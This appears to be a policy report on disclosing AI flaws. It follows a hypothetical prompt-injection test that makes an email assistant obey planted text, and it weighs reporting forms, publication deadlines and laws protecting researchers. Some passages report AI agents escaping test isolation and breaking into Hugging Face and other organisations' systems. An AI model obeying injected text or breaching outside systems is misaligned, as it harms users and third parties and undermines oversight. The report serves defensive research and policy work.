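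### Sending Dana's report

Suppose Dana has run her test 240 times between her own two mailboxes, and the planted text has taken over Alder's assistant 12 times. No harm has occurred, but a malicious stranger could use the flaw, so FLARE-AI treats her report as a vulnerability. She gives the assistant's version, says she used the website, and enters the 12 successes and 240 attempts. Those numbers are consistent with a true success rate of roughly 3 to 9 per cent, so Alder's triager knows not to give up after ten failed attempts.

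Dana has to be careful with the field for affected systems. Academics who tried an early version of the form were unsure whether to select every model that might share a flaw, and the published list of changes does not mention a remedy. If she selects all three assistants, she claims that Birch's and Cedar's have the flaw, which she hasn't tested. If she selects only Alder's, the automatic routing may not send the report to Birch and Cedar. The honest course is to name Alder's assistant as affected, explain in the description that she suspects the other two share the flaw, and add Birch and Cedar to the recipients by hand.

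FLARE-AI lets her leave out her name, but this gives her little protection from Alder, because she used an account and Alder can search its logs for the test. The optional session identifier, which helps the developer find the exact conversation, would also let Alder identify her. Anonymity may still be useful with Birch and Cedar, which have no logs of her.

Alder's disclosure policy could cause more trouble than the form. If the policy protects her only on condition that she keeps the flaw confidential until Alder agrees otherwise, as Anthropic's does, she might lose the safe harbour that the earlier steps preserved by telling two competitors, or by telling CERT/CC, which publishes on its own schedule. She would do better to report to Alder first, say that she believes others are affected, and ask for written permission to notify them or a coordinator. Vendors could avoid the problem by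 stating that researchers may always report flaws confidentially to affected companies and coordinators.

If Dana reports the flaw to CERT/CC, her report goes into VINCE, the centre's case-handling system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff at CERT/CC and in the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review such reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure to the affected developers and to companies that build on their models. They can also issue a CVE identifier. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised the FLARE-AI project, says that someone who reports a problem in one system usually isn't checking whether other vendors share it. Dana can't safely do that part of the work herself.

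### The evidence for FLARE-AI

Between June and August 2025, the designers consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers, four from coordination bodies and 14 from academia. They showed participants early versions of the form and asked what was missing or unnecessary. Security researchers also used the form to report real flaws they had already found.

After the consultation, the form included an "unknown" option, which security researchers wanted for finders who can't tell which model a product uses. It also had separate ratings for individual and societal severity, because academics pointed out that a chatbot's habit of flattering its users may do little harm to each of them but a lot to a society. Many of the fields are optional because finders wanted fewer questions and recipients wanted more.

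This is good evidence that the form is less confusing than its first draft, but not that FLARE-AI works better than the forms it would replace, because nobody compared them. Longpre and colleagues leave its effect on reporting rates, the speed of triage and coordination to future research. The participants were mostly North American and European, and 12 of the 14 academics came from universities where the paper's authors work. Because they had agreed to test a reporting form, the participants were presumably also keener on reporting than most people.

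A fair trial would be relatively easy to design. Researchers could give finders the same set of known flaws, randomly assign each finder to FLARE-AI or the developers' own forms, and record how many reports they complete and how many a triager can reproduce. Finding out whether more flaws get fixed would take longer and would depend on the developers' cooperation.

### Machine-generated reports and the load on triage

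Making it easier to report flaws also makes it easier to send bad reports. In 2026 language models can write a plausible report in seconds, even for a bug that does not exist. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for volunteer maintainers, warns of hallucinated findings and inflated severity scores. It also covers how projects can prepare for large numbers of AI-assisted reports, and argues that supplying a patch and working proof matters more than ever.

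Google's rise in duplicates and the small share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers are known to have patched both suggest that genuine reports are piling up too. All this evidence concerns ordinary software bugs. There are no comparable published counts for flaws in AI systems, but each report probably takes more work, because a triager can't dismiss a probabilistic flaw after one failed attempt to reproduce it.

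Suppose Alder receives 100 machine-written reports of prompt injection, and ten describe real flaws, each with a success rate of 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a given real flaw, the triager must run the test for it 59 times. She doesn't know which ten are real, so she has to run up to 5,900 tests, which would take about 98 hours by hand at a minute each. If every report comes with a script that runs the test and records the results, a computer can do most of this work overnight. Requiring a script is therefore fairer than capping the number of reports, although it would exclude ordinary users who notice a problem but can't write code. Vendors could accept a plain description from them and give it lower priority.

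*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* argued in 2024 that reports about machine-learning models should have to meet a statistical standard. The organisers of a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON 32 hacking conference tried this. According to Longpre and colleagues, participants received a statement of what the model was for, submitted statistically valid reports through a dedicated platform, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The event showed that outsiders can meet such a standard. But it had a defined model and a limited number of participants, and a panel that can handle disputes from a weekend event might not cope with automated reports arriving all year.

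FLARE-AI's structured reports could reduce triagers' workload because they are quicker to sort. But if a finder sends a false report to 20 organisations, all 20 have to check it, which could increase the workload. Security researchers warned the designers that near-identical reports with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that detects reports with the same meaning. The designers' list of changes made in response does not include such software. Until something like it exists, it would be sensible for finders to send an uncertain report to one coordinator to check before sending it to every developer.

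### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Some companies want to share information after something goes wrong. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the contributors. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* describes a system that would confidentially collect reports of incidents and near misses, promptly inform those affected, and turn recurring failures into shared controls.

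The proposal followed incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents left their test environments and broke into other companies' systems. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that members would have to disclose such break-ins, leaks of confidential information, and cases where an agent kept probing a live system after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also have to report certain near misses and preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials. Axios and Cybersecurity Dive both reported deadlines from the draft.

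| Deadline | What a member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Tell customers about a credible exposure of data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a first, confidential report |
| 30 days | Publish preliminary findings, subject to security, legal and investigative limits |
| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

The 30-day limit is much weaker than the others because a company's lawyers can nearly always find a legal reason to wait. The four-day report is the more valuable commitment because it would let SAFE warn others while the same failure might still be happening elsewhere.

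Members of the alliance would get no formal safe harbour for what they disclose. Axios reported that the alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of sharing information about threats, and quoted NVIDIA's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, as saying there had been "very little pushback". Companies risk nothing by agreeing with a draft, so his remark is weak evidence that they will report promptly once a report could be used against them. Even if a private exchange promised to keep a report confidential, a court might still be able to demand it.

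The gap could be worse for researchers. The alliance wants independent researchers to take part, and under the draft "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A researcher whose test agent accidentally accessed a stranger's server would have to report it within four business days, however careful she had been. That is a sound rule for learning from accidents, but the report would also be a written account of a possible CFAA violation. A researcher without a legal department would be unwise to join on those terms.

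SAFE would not help Dana much in any case, because it is mainly for organisations reporting incidents involving their own AI systems. She has found a flaw in someone else's system, and the flaw has not yet hurt anyone. If a stranger later used it to take a customer's mail, Alder might have to report the incident, provided Alder had joined. Cybersecurity Dive noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance. In early September the alliance still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

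A voluntary scheme can collect near misses that the law leaves out. LawAI notes that laws in California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report four categories of "critical safety incidents", three of which cover only incidents that cause actual harm. It was unclear whether the agents' break-in at Hugging Face fell under any of the four.

### When to publish a flaw that nobody can fully fix

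When a flaw affects several developers and has no complete fix, they may never all repair it. The finder then needs another basis for deciding whether and when to publish. She can set a fixed deadline, publish a warning without the working details, or withhold the flaw altogether.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw, if the threat is unusually serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established standard. The rule dates from November 2000 (Route Fifty, *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, 2000). Project Zero allows 90 days, but plans to reduce this to 30 in 2028.

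A common date is especially useful when many vendors are involved, because the slowest one can't hold up the rest. It also limits leaks. Suppose each vendor has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the flaw in any month. With one vendor, the chance of a leak during a five-month embargo is about 5 per cent. With 28 vendors, the number that the *Whisper Leak* researchers notified, it is about 76 per cent. The 1 per cent figure is invented and real leaks are not independent, but the risk does grow quickly with the number of people who know.

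The *Whisper Leak* dates also show that a short deadline can pass before developers have protected their customers. Mistral had acted by September and Microsoft by October, so a 45-day deadline from the June notice would probably have passed before either had acted, and a 90-day deadline before Microsoft had. A firm date might have made them act faster.

Some people have always thought that even 45 days was too long. When CERT/CC introduced its rule, a critic named Paller told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he conceded that the centre could hardly satisfy both sides. His objection is strongest when customers can protect themselves without a patch. Customers using an AI assistant can often do this by restricting what it reads.

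VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* applies the fixed deadline most strictly. The company, which researches vulnerabilities, gives vendors 120 days with no extensions, or seven days if it finds that someone is exploiting the flaw. It will not join disclosure programmes that forbid publication. If a vendor says it won't fix the flaw or issue an advisory, VulnCheck may drop the timetable and publish at once.

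That last rule makes sense for a product with one vendor, since there is no reason to wait for a repair that isn't coming, but it should not be applied to a shared flaw. If Cedar refused to act in the first week and Dana published, she would expose Alder's and Birch's customers while those companies were still working on a repair. One developer's refusal should neither shorten nor lengthen the time given to the others.

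The finder can announce the flaw, the products it affects, what an attacker could do with it and how customers can reduce the risk, but withhold the input that triggers it. CERT/CC took a similar approach in 2000, when it said it would publish vulnerabilities but not distribute exploit details. Partial publication gives customers the information they need most, and the finder can release the input once the flaw is fixed or the affected model is retired.

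How much a public summary reveals depends on the flaw. Someone who read only a summary of the attack by Carlini and colleagues would still have to work out much of the mathematics. But a jailbreak may be little more than an idea expressed in plain English, so describing it tells readers how to do it. The overviews in CERT/CC's two notes from 2025 outline each technique in a few sentences, which was probably enough for a determined reader to start experimenting. For such flaws, a cautious notice would name the affected products and the kind of harm, but omit both the idea and the wording of the prompt.

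Partial publication also hinders science, because other researchers can't check a claim without the method, and a vendor can announce a fix that outsiders can't test. The finder could reduce this problem by giving the full details to a coordinator or a few independent researchers, who can confirm the result and repeat the test on later models.

The case for not publishing a flaw is strongest when publication would help attackers much more than it would help people defend themselves. A clear example is a reliable way to get weapons instructions from a downloadable model, because the developer can't recall the copies and the public can't do much with the warning. OpenAI's biology bounty requires secrecy for similar reasons. Researchers should still report the flaw privately to the developers, so that their next models can resist the attack.

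For most other flaws, silence is hard to justify for long. Someone else may find the flaw, and customers who don't know about it will keep trusting the product. Without public pressure, the developer may also stop working on a fix. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* takes a middle course, reporting its findings about email agents but withholding the CVE identifiers.

Partial publication on a fixed date seems the best choice for Dana's flaw. She could tell all the developers at the start that she will publish a warning in 90 days, or sooner if she learns that attackers are using the flaw. The warning would advise customers to stop their assistants from opening documents from strangers. It would give her success rate against Alder's assistant but not the text she planted. She should name Birch and Cedar only if they or a coordinator have confirmed that their products are affected. She could then set a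 second date for publishing the full method, late enough for Alder to retrain its model, and repeat her 240 tests before deciding whether to keep that date.

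## Tests that produce illegal content or reach other people's systems

Dana could run her test 240 times because both mailboxes were hers and the assistant revealed only messages she had made up. A developer's safe harbour suits tests like that, but it works much less well if a test produces something that is a crime to possess or reaches someone else's computer. Alder can waive its own legal claims and authorise access to its own servers, but it can't make an illegal image legal or grant access to another company's system.

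### When the output is a crime to possess

Suppose Alder adds an image generator to its assistant, and Dana suspects that it can produce child sexual abuse material. If she tests this directly and the safeguards fail, she has made an illegal image, whatever Alder has promised her.

UK law treats realistic synthetic images of child sexual abuse like photographs. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to "pseudo-photographs" in 1994. Cartoon-like images can fall under a separate offence from 2009. Daniel Jackson, a criminal lawyer quoted in the article, sees a grey area between the two offences for images that are highly realistic but recognisably artificial. A researcher whose tests produce such images could be charged with either offence.

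Text can be illegal too. In the UK, it is an offence to possess advice on how to abuse children sexually, so a researcher can't assume that testing a chatbot is legally safe just because it produces no images.

Longpre and colleagues discuss these cases under the heading of strict liability, which applies regardless of intent, so good faith is no defence. The label is slightly too strong for the UK, where the Criminal Justice Act 1988 gives someone charged with possession a defence if they prove they had a legitimate reason. But that defence does not cover making an image, which a successful test does. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from such testing or facing "significant legal risk".

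Most companies have therefore used what the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls "indirect and imperfect methods" in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. A model may pass an indirect test and still fail a direct one.

### Reporting without sending the evidence

A good report of an ordinary flaw includes proof, but when the proof is illegal content, attaching it may be a further offence, and the person who triages the report may be unable to keep it legally. A tool that sends one report to many organisations could make the problem worse.

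Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on child sexual abuse material. The forms from OpenAI and Anthropic gave none, although image generators are among the products most likely to produce such material. Google's programme directs researchers to report illegal content through a separate channel that the public can also use.

FLARE-AI's first question sends reports of such material, real or synthetic, to the authorities. Child-safety experts had warned the designers that a reporting tool might accidentally spread illegal material.

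This is a sensible precaution, but the question is too narrow for some countries. In the UK, for example, it can also be a crime to create a sexual image of a real adult without consent. Referring the finder to the authorities also means that the developer, who could retrain the model, won't learn of the flaw unless someone passes the report on. The finder could tell the developer which product failed and when, without attaching the image or the prompt, and the developer could then check its own logs. She should speak to a lawyer first, because the message might be an admission that she made the image.

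### The UK's authorised testers

The UK has chosen to authorise a few testers instead of protecting everyone who acts in good faith. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* announced in November 2025 that ministers would be able to designate AI developers and charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers. The foundation, which works to remove child abuse images from the internet, had recorded 426 AI-related cases so far that year, up from 199 in 2024, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*.

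The government made the change by amending the Crime and Policing Bill, which already allowed some testing of tools that generate child abuse images. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson explained in *L Hanson to L Davies of Gower* that the new clauses extended the permitted testing to cover extreme pornography, advice on grooming, and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

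Under section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a tester may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool, such as an image model retrained for abuse, to create prohibited material. She may also test whether a tool can create such material, whatever its intended use. The tools she could test this way would include Alder's image generator.

The section has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to create a defence. They must first make regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester, without a vote in Parliament. The 2025 announcement would therefore not protect a researcher who relied on it to begin testing.

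The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations and the Secretary of State. AISI planned to design them with the Home Office after consulting industry, charities, police and academics. The conditions are meant to stop images leaking, limit each test and protect the wellbeing of the people who look at the results. Ministers can charge testers fees, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and make a breach of conditions a crime punishable by a fine. In the Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025), the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards".

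The Act refers to authorised "persons", so an individual could in theory qualify, but AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number of organisations". Dana works alone, so she would have little chance of being authorised.

Authorisation would not cover every offence a tester might commit. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists the offences to which the defence can apply, and they concern obscene, abusive or intimate material, not unauthorised access to a computer. A charity that wants to test a hosted model would therefore need the state's permission to produce the images and, if the test might amount to unauthorised access, the developer's permission too. A developer could still keep the charity out to avoid scrutiny, unless the model's weights are already public.

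The list includes pornographic images of strangulation but omits new offences covering images of sex between relatives and of people who are, or pretend to be, under 16. According to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), these offences took effect on 6 November 2026, and someone with a legitimate reason for possessing such an image has a defence. A tester whose model produced one would have to rely on that defence unless ministers used their power to extend the list.

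The Act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. Once it is, a researcher could commit it just by downloading such a tool to study it. She could try to prove that she was acting to prevent or investigate crime, but the Act has no defence specifically for independent researchers. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says that the testing defence could let approved organisations possess these tools.

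### Whether licensing is the right approach

Some critics think the scheme demands too little of developers. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* noted that some campaigners wanted more, and Digital Watch reported that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but wanted testing to be mandatory. Her point is strong because permission to test helps only developers that want to test. A company with weak safeguards has less reason to look for failures it would then have to fix.

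But every direct test risks creating more illegal images, and making every small developer run one would give many more people access to such material. A better rule might require high-risk image models to pass testing by an authorised body before developers can release them. AISI acknowledges, though, that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that offenders can download and run on their own machines.

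The case for licensing is stronger here than for most AI research. Repeating Dana's email test does no harm, but each repetition of an image test may produce another image that resembles a real child. The drawback of licensing is that the people who first notice a failure will often be outsiders without a licence. An authorised charity could accept their reports of suspected failures without requiring evidence, and run the tests itself. People like Dana could then contribute without handling the material, and the public would not have to rely only on developers' tests of their own products.

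A researcher may have a simpler option for intimate images of adults. The UK offence depends on the absence of consent, so she should be able to test an image tool on a photograph of herself. The developer's terms might still forbid this, but a developer's safe harbour can address that.

### The position in the United States

US federal law gives researchers a much narrower defence. The main possession offence, section 2252A of title 18 of the US Code, applies to people who act knowingly, and it covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child. A person charged with possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images, let no one else see them, and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement.

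That defence may help a researcher who gets such an image by accident while testing something else, but it is poorly suited to a planned test. To measure a generator's 5 per cent failure rate with any confidence, a researcher would have to collect more than two such images. Sending even one to the developer as proof would forfeit the defence. The defence also applies only to possession, so it does not cover a charge of producing or distributing the image.

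The US Constitution may give a wholly invented image more protection than it would have in the UK. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show children, partly because no real child was involved in making them. Congress then passed narrower rules. A researcher would be unwise to rely on this protection, because she can't know beforehand what a model will draw or whether the result will resemble a real child.

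The Justice Department's charging policy for good-faith security research covers only the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so it doesn't protect researchers who test whether a model produces illegal content. Federal guidance on such testing, which the 2024 safe-harbour paper requested, could arrive faster than a statute and would reassure some researchers, but it wouldn't bind state prosecutors. Licensing on the British model would give the chosen testers more certainty but would help far fewer people.

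### When an agent leaves the test

A company's safe harbour covers only the systems it controls. Testers can easily respect that limit when they choose every target themselves, but it is harder with an AI agent, which chooses many of its own steps and may take one the tester never considered.

The best-known examples from 2026 come from AI developers' tests of their own models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal evaluations of hacking ability in which OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and research. OpenAI had not instructed them to target Hugging Face.

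*EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) describes breaches of numerous outside websites, including the Australian healthcare system's, during companies' tests. EFF is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights organisation.

These security tests probably do not meet the standard definition of good-faith research, which covers access only if its purpose is to find or fix a security flaw. OpenAI was measuring what its models could do and had no plan to examine Hugging Face's computers. It could accurately say that it was looking for flaws in its own models, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in that search.

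The definition also requires that the work be designed to avoid harm, and the dispute is over how much care is enough. OpenAI had controls, but it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, so the isolation around them needed to be stronger than usual. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argue that better isolation and monitoring, both long-established practices, could have prevented the incident or reduced its effects.

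McKinney and Python go further, saying that basic precautions would likely have prevented such incidents. That is harder to establish, because the models were good at finding ways round security controls, and the isolation was itself one. EFF's case for better monitoring is more convincing, because someone watching closely could have stopped the agents even after the isolation had failed.

OpenAI does better on the use of results, since it investigated the incident and published its findings. But publishing them can't make up for taking too little care beforehand. An independent researcher whose agent had broken into Hugging Face would have had the same difficulty in claiming good faith, and probably less legal help.

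Failing to meet the definition doesn't make the company a criminal. The CFAA's access offence requires intent, and OpenAI apparently did not intend anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems. Oddly, a careful researcher may commit an offence by deliberately opening one stranger's file to prove that a bug is real, even though a company whose badly contained agents do far more damage may not. The company might still face a negligence claim, but the victim would have to prove its losses and that the company took too little care.

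### How soon the victims knew

Vendors expect outside researchers to report a flaw quickly and to disclose any data they reach by mistake. The developers were slower when their own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were the likely cause, which was too late for a warning to help Hugging Face.

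Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported a longer gap. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, but the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. In both cases, the public announcement doesn't establish exactly how promptly the company privately told the victims.

Late detection is probably a larger problem than reluctance to report. According to McKinney and Python, developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they had not monitored their tests adequately. A duty to notify victims within a few days would achieve little if the period began only when the developer noticed the breach, since a company that watched its tests less closely would have longer to report. Any notification rule therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their tests.

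### What EFF and OpenAI want from lawmakers

Writing for EFF in September, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues urged lawmakers to focus on the risks these incidents had demonstrated rather than on doomsday scenarios. They want legislation to close gaps in existing law so that AI companies can't take unreasonable risks with the public's security. The November paper by McKinney and Python likewise starts from precautions the companies could already have taken.

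OpenAI also wants stronger safety and security standards, but it would spread the duties more widely, with governments requiring model developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. It also wants people who defend computer systems to have advanced AI, because it believes they have a brief chance to fix weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. Better defences would reduce the damage from a test that got out of control. But a website's weak security is a poor excuse for a company whose agents broke into it, and a law that imposed duties on everyone could obscure who had caused the breach.

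Strict containment can make tests less realistic. A model that can't reach the internet may behave differently from one that can, and a developer that never tests with reduced safeguards may underestimate what an attacker could do with a stolen copy. This is a good reason to run more realistic tests, but not where strangers bear the risk. A developer can build imitation websites for its agents, or ask the owners of real ones for permission.

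EFF can be concerned about careless testing and still support protecting outside researchers. Its lawyers represented the students whom the Boston transit authority sued in 2008 over their planned conference talk. But a duty on companies to test safely does not give researchers a legal defence, so lawmakers would have to provide one separately.

They would also have to decide who owes the duty. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues write of tests run by an AI "developer or deployer", and a court might treat Dana as a deployer if she used an agent to check her own mailboxes. She could not meet a requirement for full-time monitoring that would be modest for OpenAI. A fair law would scale the precautions to what the agent can do and reach. Dana could then meet her duty by restricting the agent to her two accounts, keeping a log, and stopping to warn the owner if it reached anything else.

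## Which legislatures protect good-faith researchers

Portugal and Belgium protect outside researchers in their criminal law. In both countries, someone who looks for a flaw by entering a computer system without permission escapes punishment if she meets set conditions. A vendor can't withdraw this protection, which applies even if the vendor hasn't promised safe harbour. But legislators in both countries had ordinary security flaws in mind, and some of the conditions are awkward to apply to AI systems.

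### Portugal's conditions

Portugal published Decree-Law 125/2025 on 4 December 2025. According to Ciberia's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*, the decree-law took effect on 3 April 2026. It amended the country's cybercrime law to add an article on acts that are "not punishable due to public interest in cybersecurity". According to Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution*, the added article covers conduct such as unauthorised access and data interception.

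The researcher must act solely to identify flaws and contribute to better cybersecurity, and must not intend to make money beyond her normal professional pay. An employee of a security firm easily meets the second condition, but a teacher who hunts for bugs at weekends in the hope of a bounty might not, because bounties aren't her normal pay. However, a vendor that offers a bounty has usually authorised the testing, so she has less need of the exemption.

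A researcher may not disrupt a service or steal personal information, and the law bans outright flooding a system with traffic, phishing, stealing passwords and installing malware. This list is easier to follow than the American requirement that research be "designed to avoid any harm", but it leaves less room for accidents. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) reports that the law accepts some unanticipated technical overreach if the purpose was legitimate.

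Dana's planted text deceives a program, not a person, and she sends it only to herself, so it shouldn't count as phishing. It probably would if she sent the document to one of Alder's customers under a false name.

The statute requires the researcher to report quickly to the system's owner, the data protection regulator and Portugal's National Cybersecurity Centre. If Alder, the vendor, forbids her in its disclosure policy to tell anyone else until it agrees, she has to choose between the statute and Alder's promise. She should follow the statute, because only it protects her from prosecution.

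Finally, she must keep any data she collects secret and delete it within 10 days after the owner fixes the flaw. The date of the fix is clear for the file-storage bug, but it may not be for a flaw in a language model. Suppose Alder retrains its assistant and the success rate of Dana's attack falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If that counts as a fix, she has 10 days to delete her records, including any she would need to check whether the flaw returns in the next model. If it doesn't, the 10 days never begin, and her duty of secrecy has no obvious end. A sensible court would apply the rule only to other people's data, which would exclude Dana's invented messages, but Hackread describes the duty as covering "any data".

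### Belgium's 24-hour notice

Belgium introduced an exemption for good-faith researchers in February 2023 and kept it in its cybersecurity law of 26 April 2024. Researchers must act without intent to defraud or cause harm, and may do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm that a vulnerability exists. They must send a short notice to the organisation responsible and to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, and a full report within 72 hours. They may not publish without the centre's consent.

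These strict deadlines suit intermittent flaws better than one might expect. Dana's attack worked 12 times in 240 attempts. If it first succeeded on her twentieth attempt, she could send the short notice that day, reporting that the assistant had once obeyed a stranger's text, and spend the next two days measuring how often it does so. Under a deadline for a single complete report, she would have had to report late or without a reliable measurement.

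The limit on necessary conduct raises the same problem as IBM's rule that researchers stop testing once they have confirmed a flaw. A single success is enough to confirm a flaw, so further tests to measure the success rate may not be protected. However, a court could reasonably treat that measurement as part of confirming the flaw.

Under the Belgian rule on publication, Dana would need an official's agreement to publish a warning after 90 days, as she plans to. American researchers would probably dislike giving the state this power. Needing the centre's agreement is better than needing the vendor's, because the centre has no product to protect. Still, a vendor that never fully repairs a flaw could keep asking the centre for more time, and a researcher who published anyway would risk losing her protection.

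The CyberUp Campaign, which wants similar protection in the UK, has proposed a defence with four principles. The table compares it with the two laws already in force.

| | Portugal | Belgium | CyberUp's proposal for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Solely to find flaws and improve cybersecurity | No intent to defraud or harm | Good faith |
| Limits on conduct | No harm, and no use of listed methods | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Benefits outweigh harms, and reasonable steps reduce the risk |
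| Who must receive a report | Owner, data protection regulator and national centre | Owner and national centre | Not among the four principles |
| Time for reporting | At once | 24 hours for a notice, 72 for a full report | Not among the four principles |
| Payment | Normal professional pay only | No separate condition | No separate condition |
| Competence | No separate condition | No separate condition | Required |
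| Effect | The act is not punishable | The act is not an offence | A defence to argue in court |

### Jailbreaks and biased output

Both laws were part of national legislation to implement NIS2, the European Union's 2022 directive on the security of networks and information systems. NIS2 defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw in a digital product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage or disrupt such systems or otherwise harm them, their users "and other persons".

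Dana's prompt injection easily fits these definitions, because a stranger could use it to read a customer's email. A jailbreak fits less clearly. If it gets Alder's assistant to write working malware, the people the malware harms are "other persons", and a researcher could fairly say that finding the jailbreak improves cybersecurity. If the assistant only writes an insulting poem, the jailbreak is hard to call a cyber threat. Instructions for a chemical weapon fall somewhere in between, because they could hurt a great many people but not through a computer system, and a court might expect the threat to involve one.

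Research into biased output almost certainly falls outside both exemptions. When an assistant writes colder replies to people with foreign names, the harm occurs in normal use, without anyone exploiting a weakness. Portugal's requirement that the research serve cybersecurity also suggests that its exemption doesn't cover bias research.

This gap matters less than a similar gap in a vendor's promise would. The exemptions lift criminal liability for acts such as breaking into a system, and someone who measures bias by asking questions through her own account usually hasn't broken into anything. She is more likely to lose her account or face a claim for breach of contract, and neither law obliges a company to keep an account open. The gap becomes serious when the model is behind a technical barrier, as with the encrypted assistant on Dana's phone. A researcher could then face a criminal charge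 for a bias test but not for a security test that used the same method.

Each exemption also changes only the law of the country that passed it. If Dana lived in Lisbon and Alder's servers were in California, Portuguese prosecutors would have to respect her exemption, but Alder could still sue her under the CFAA in an American court.

### The UK's offence of unauthorised access

The UK has no comparable exemption. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, it is an offence to make a computer perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't have to succeed, cause damage or obtain anything. Good motives are no defence, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

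Access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control that kind of access nor consent from someone who does. Dana has Alder's consent to use its assistant, so her tests on her own mailboxes look lawful. But because consent must cover the particular *kind* of access, Alder could argue that its terms allowed her to use the assistant and not to attack it. That argument has been weaker in the United States since *Van Buren*. Dana could reply that the terms limit what she does with her access, not what she may access. An English court might accept her reply, but no rule settles the point in her favour.

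The CyberUp Campaign said in its January 2026 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* that the act "inadvertently criminalises" research on vulnerabilities and threats. In a survey it published in 2020, 80 per cent of security professionals worried that they might be prosecuted for doing their jobs. The survey shows that the worry is common in the profession, but it probably attracted people who already shared the campaign's concern, so the true share may be lower.

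Researchers can be harmed even when they aren't prosecuted. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* describes how police came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, after wrongly connecting his research with WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017. A statutory defence might not have prevented the visit, because the police were mistaken about his research and a defence applies only once someone has been charged, but it might have made him less anxious about what would happen next.

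### CyberUp's four principles

Under CyberUp's framework, a defendant could rely on a statutory defence if the benefits of her actions outweighed the potential harms, she took all reasonable steps to minimise the risks, she acted honestly and in good faith, and she was competent to do the work.

The first principle makes this proposal better suited to AI than the Portuguese and Belgian laws, because it does not require the benefits to concern computer security. A researcher who got past a barrier to find out whether a hiring tool rejects women could point to the benefit for applicants. That advantage would disappear if Parliament restricted the defence to security work, as campaigners usually ask. Lord Holmes, a peer who has long campaigned for reform, writes in *Computer Misuse Act reform is overdue* of protecting professionals who do "legitimate vulnerability research and threat intelligence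 activities".

The competence principle could count against people like Dana, who has no employer and perhaps no certificate, though her tests were more careful than many professionals'. Courts could judge competence by how well she planned and carried out the test. This would be fairer than asking for qualifications and more relevant to AI, where a good statistician may test a model better than an accredited network specialist.

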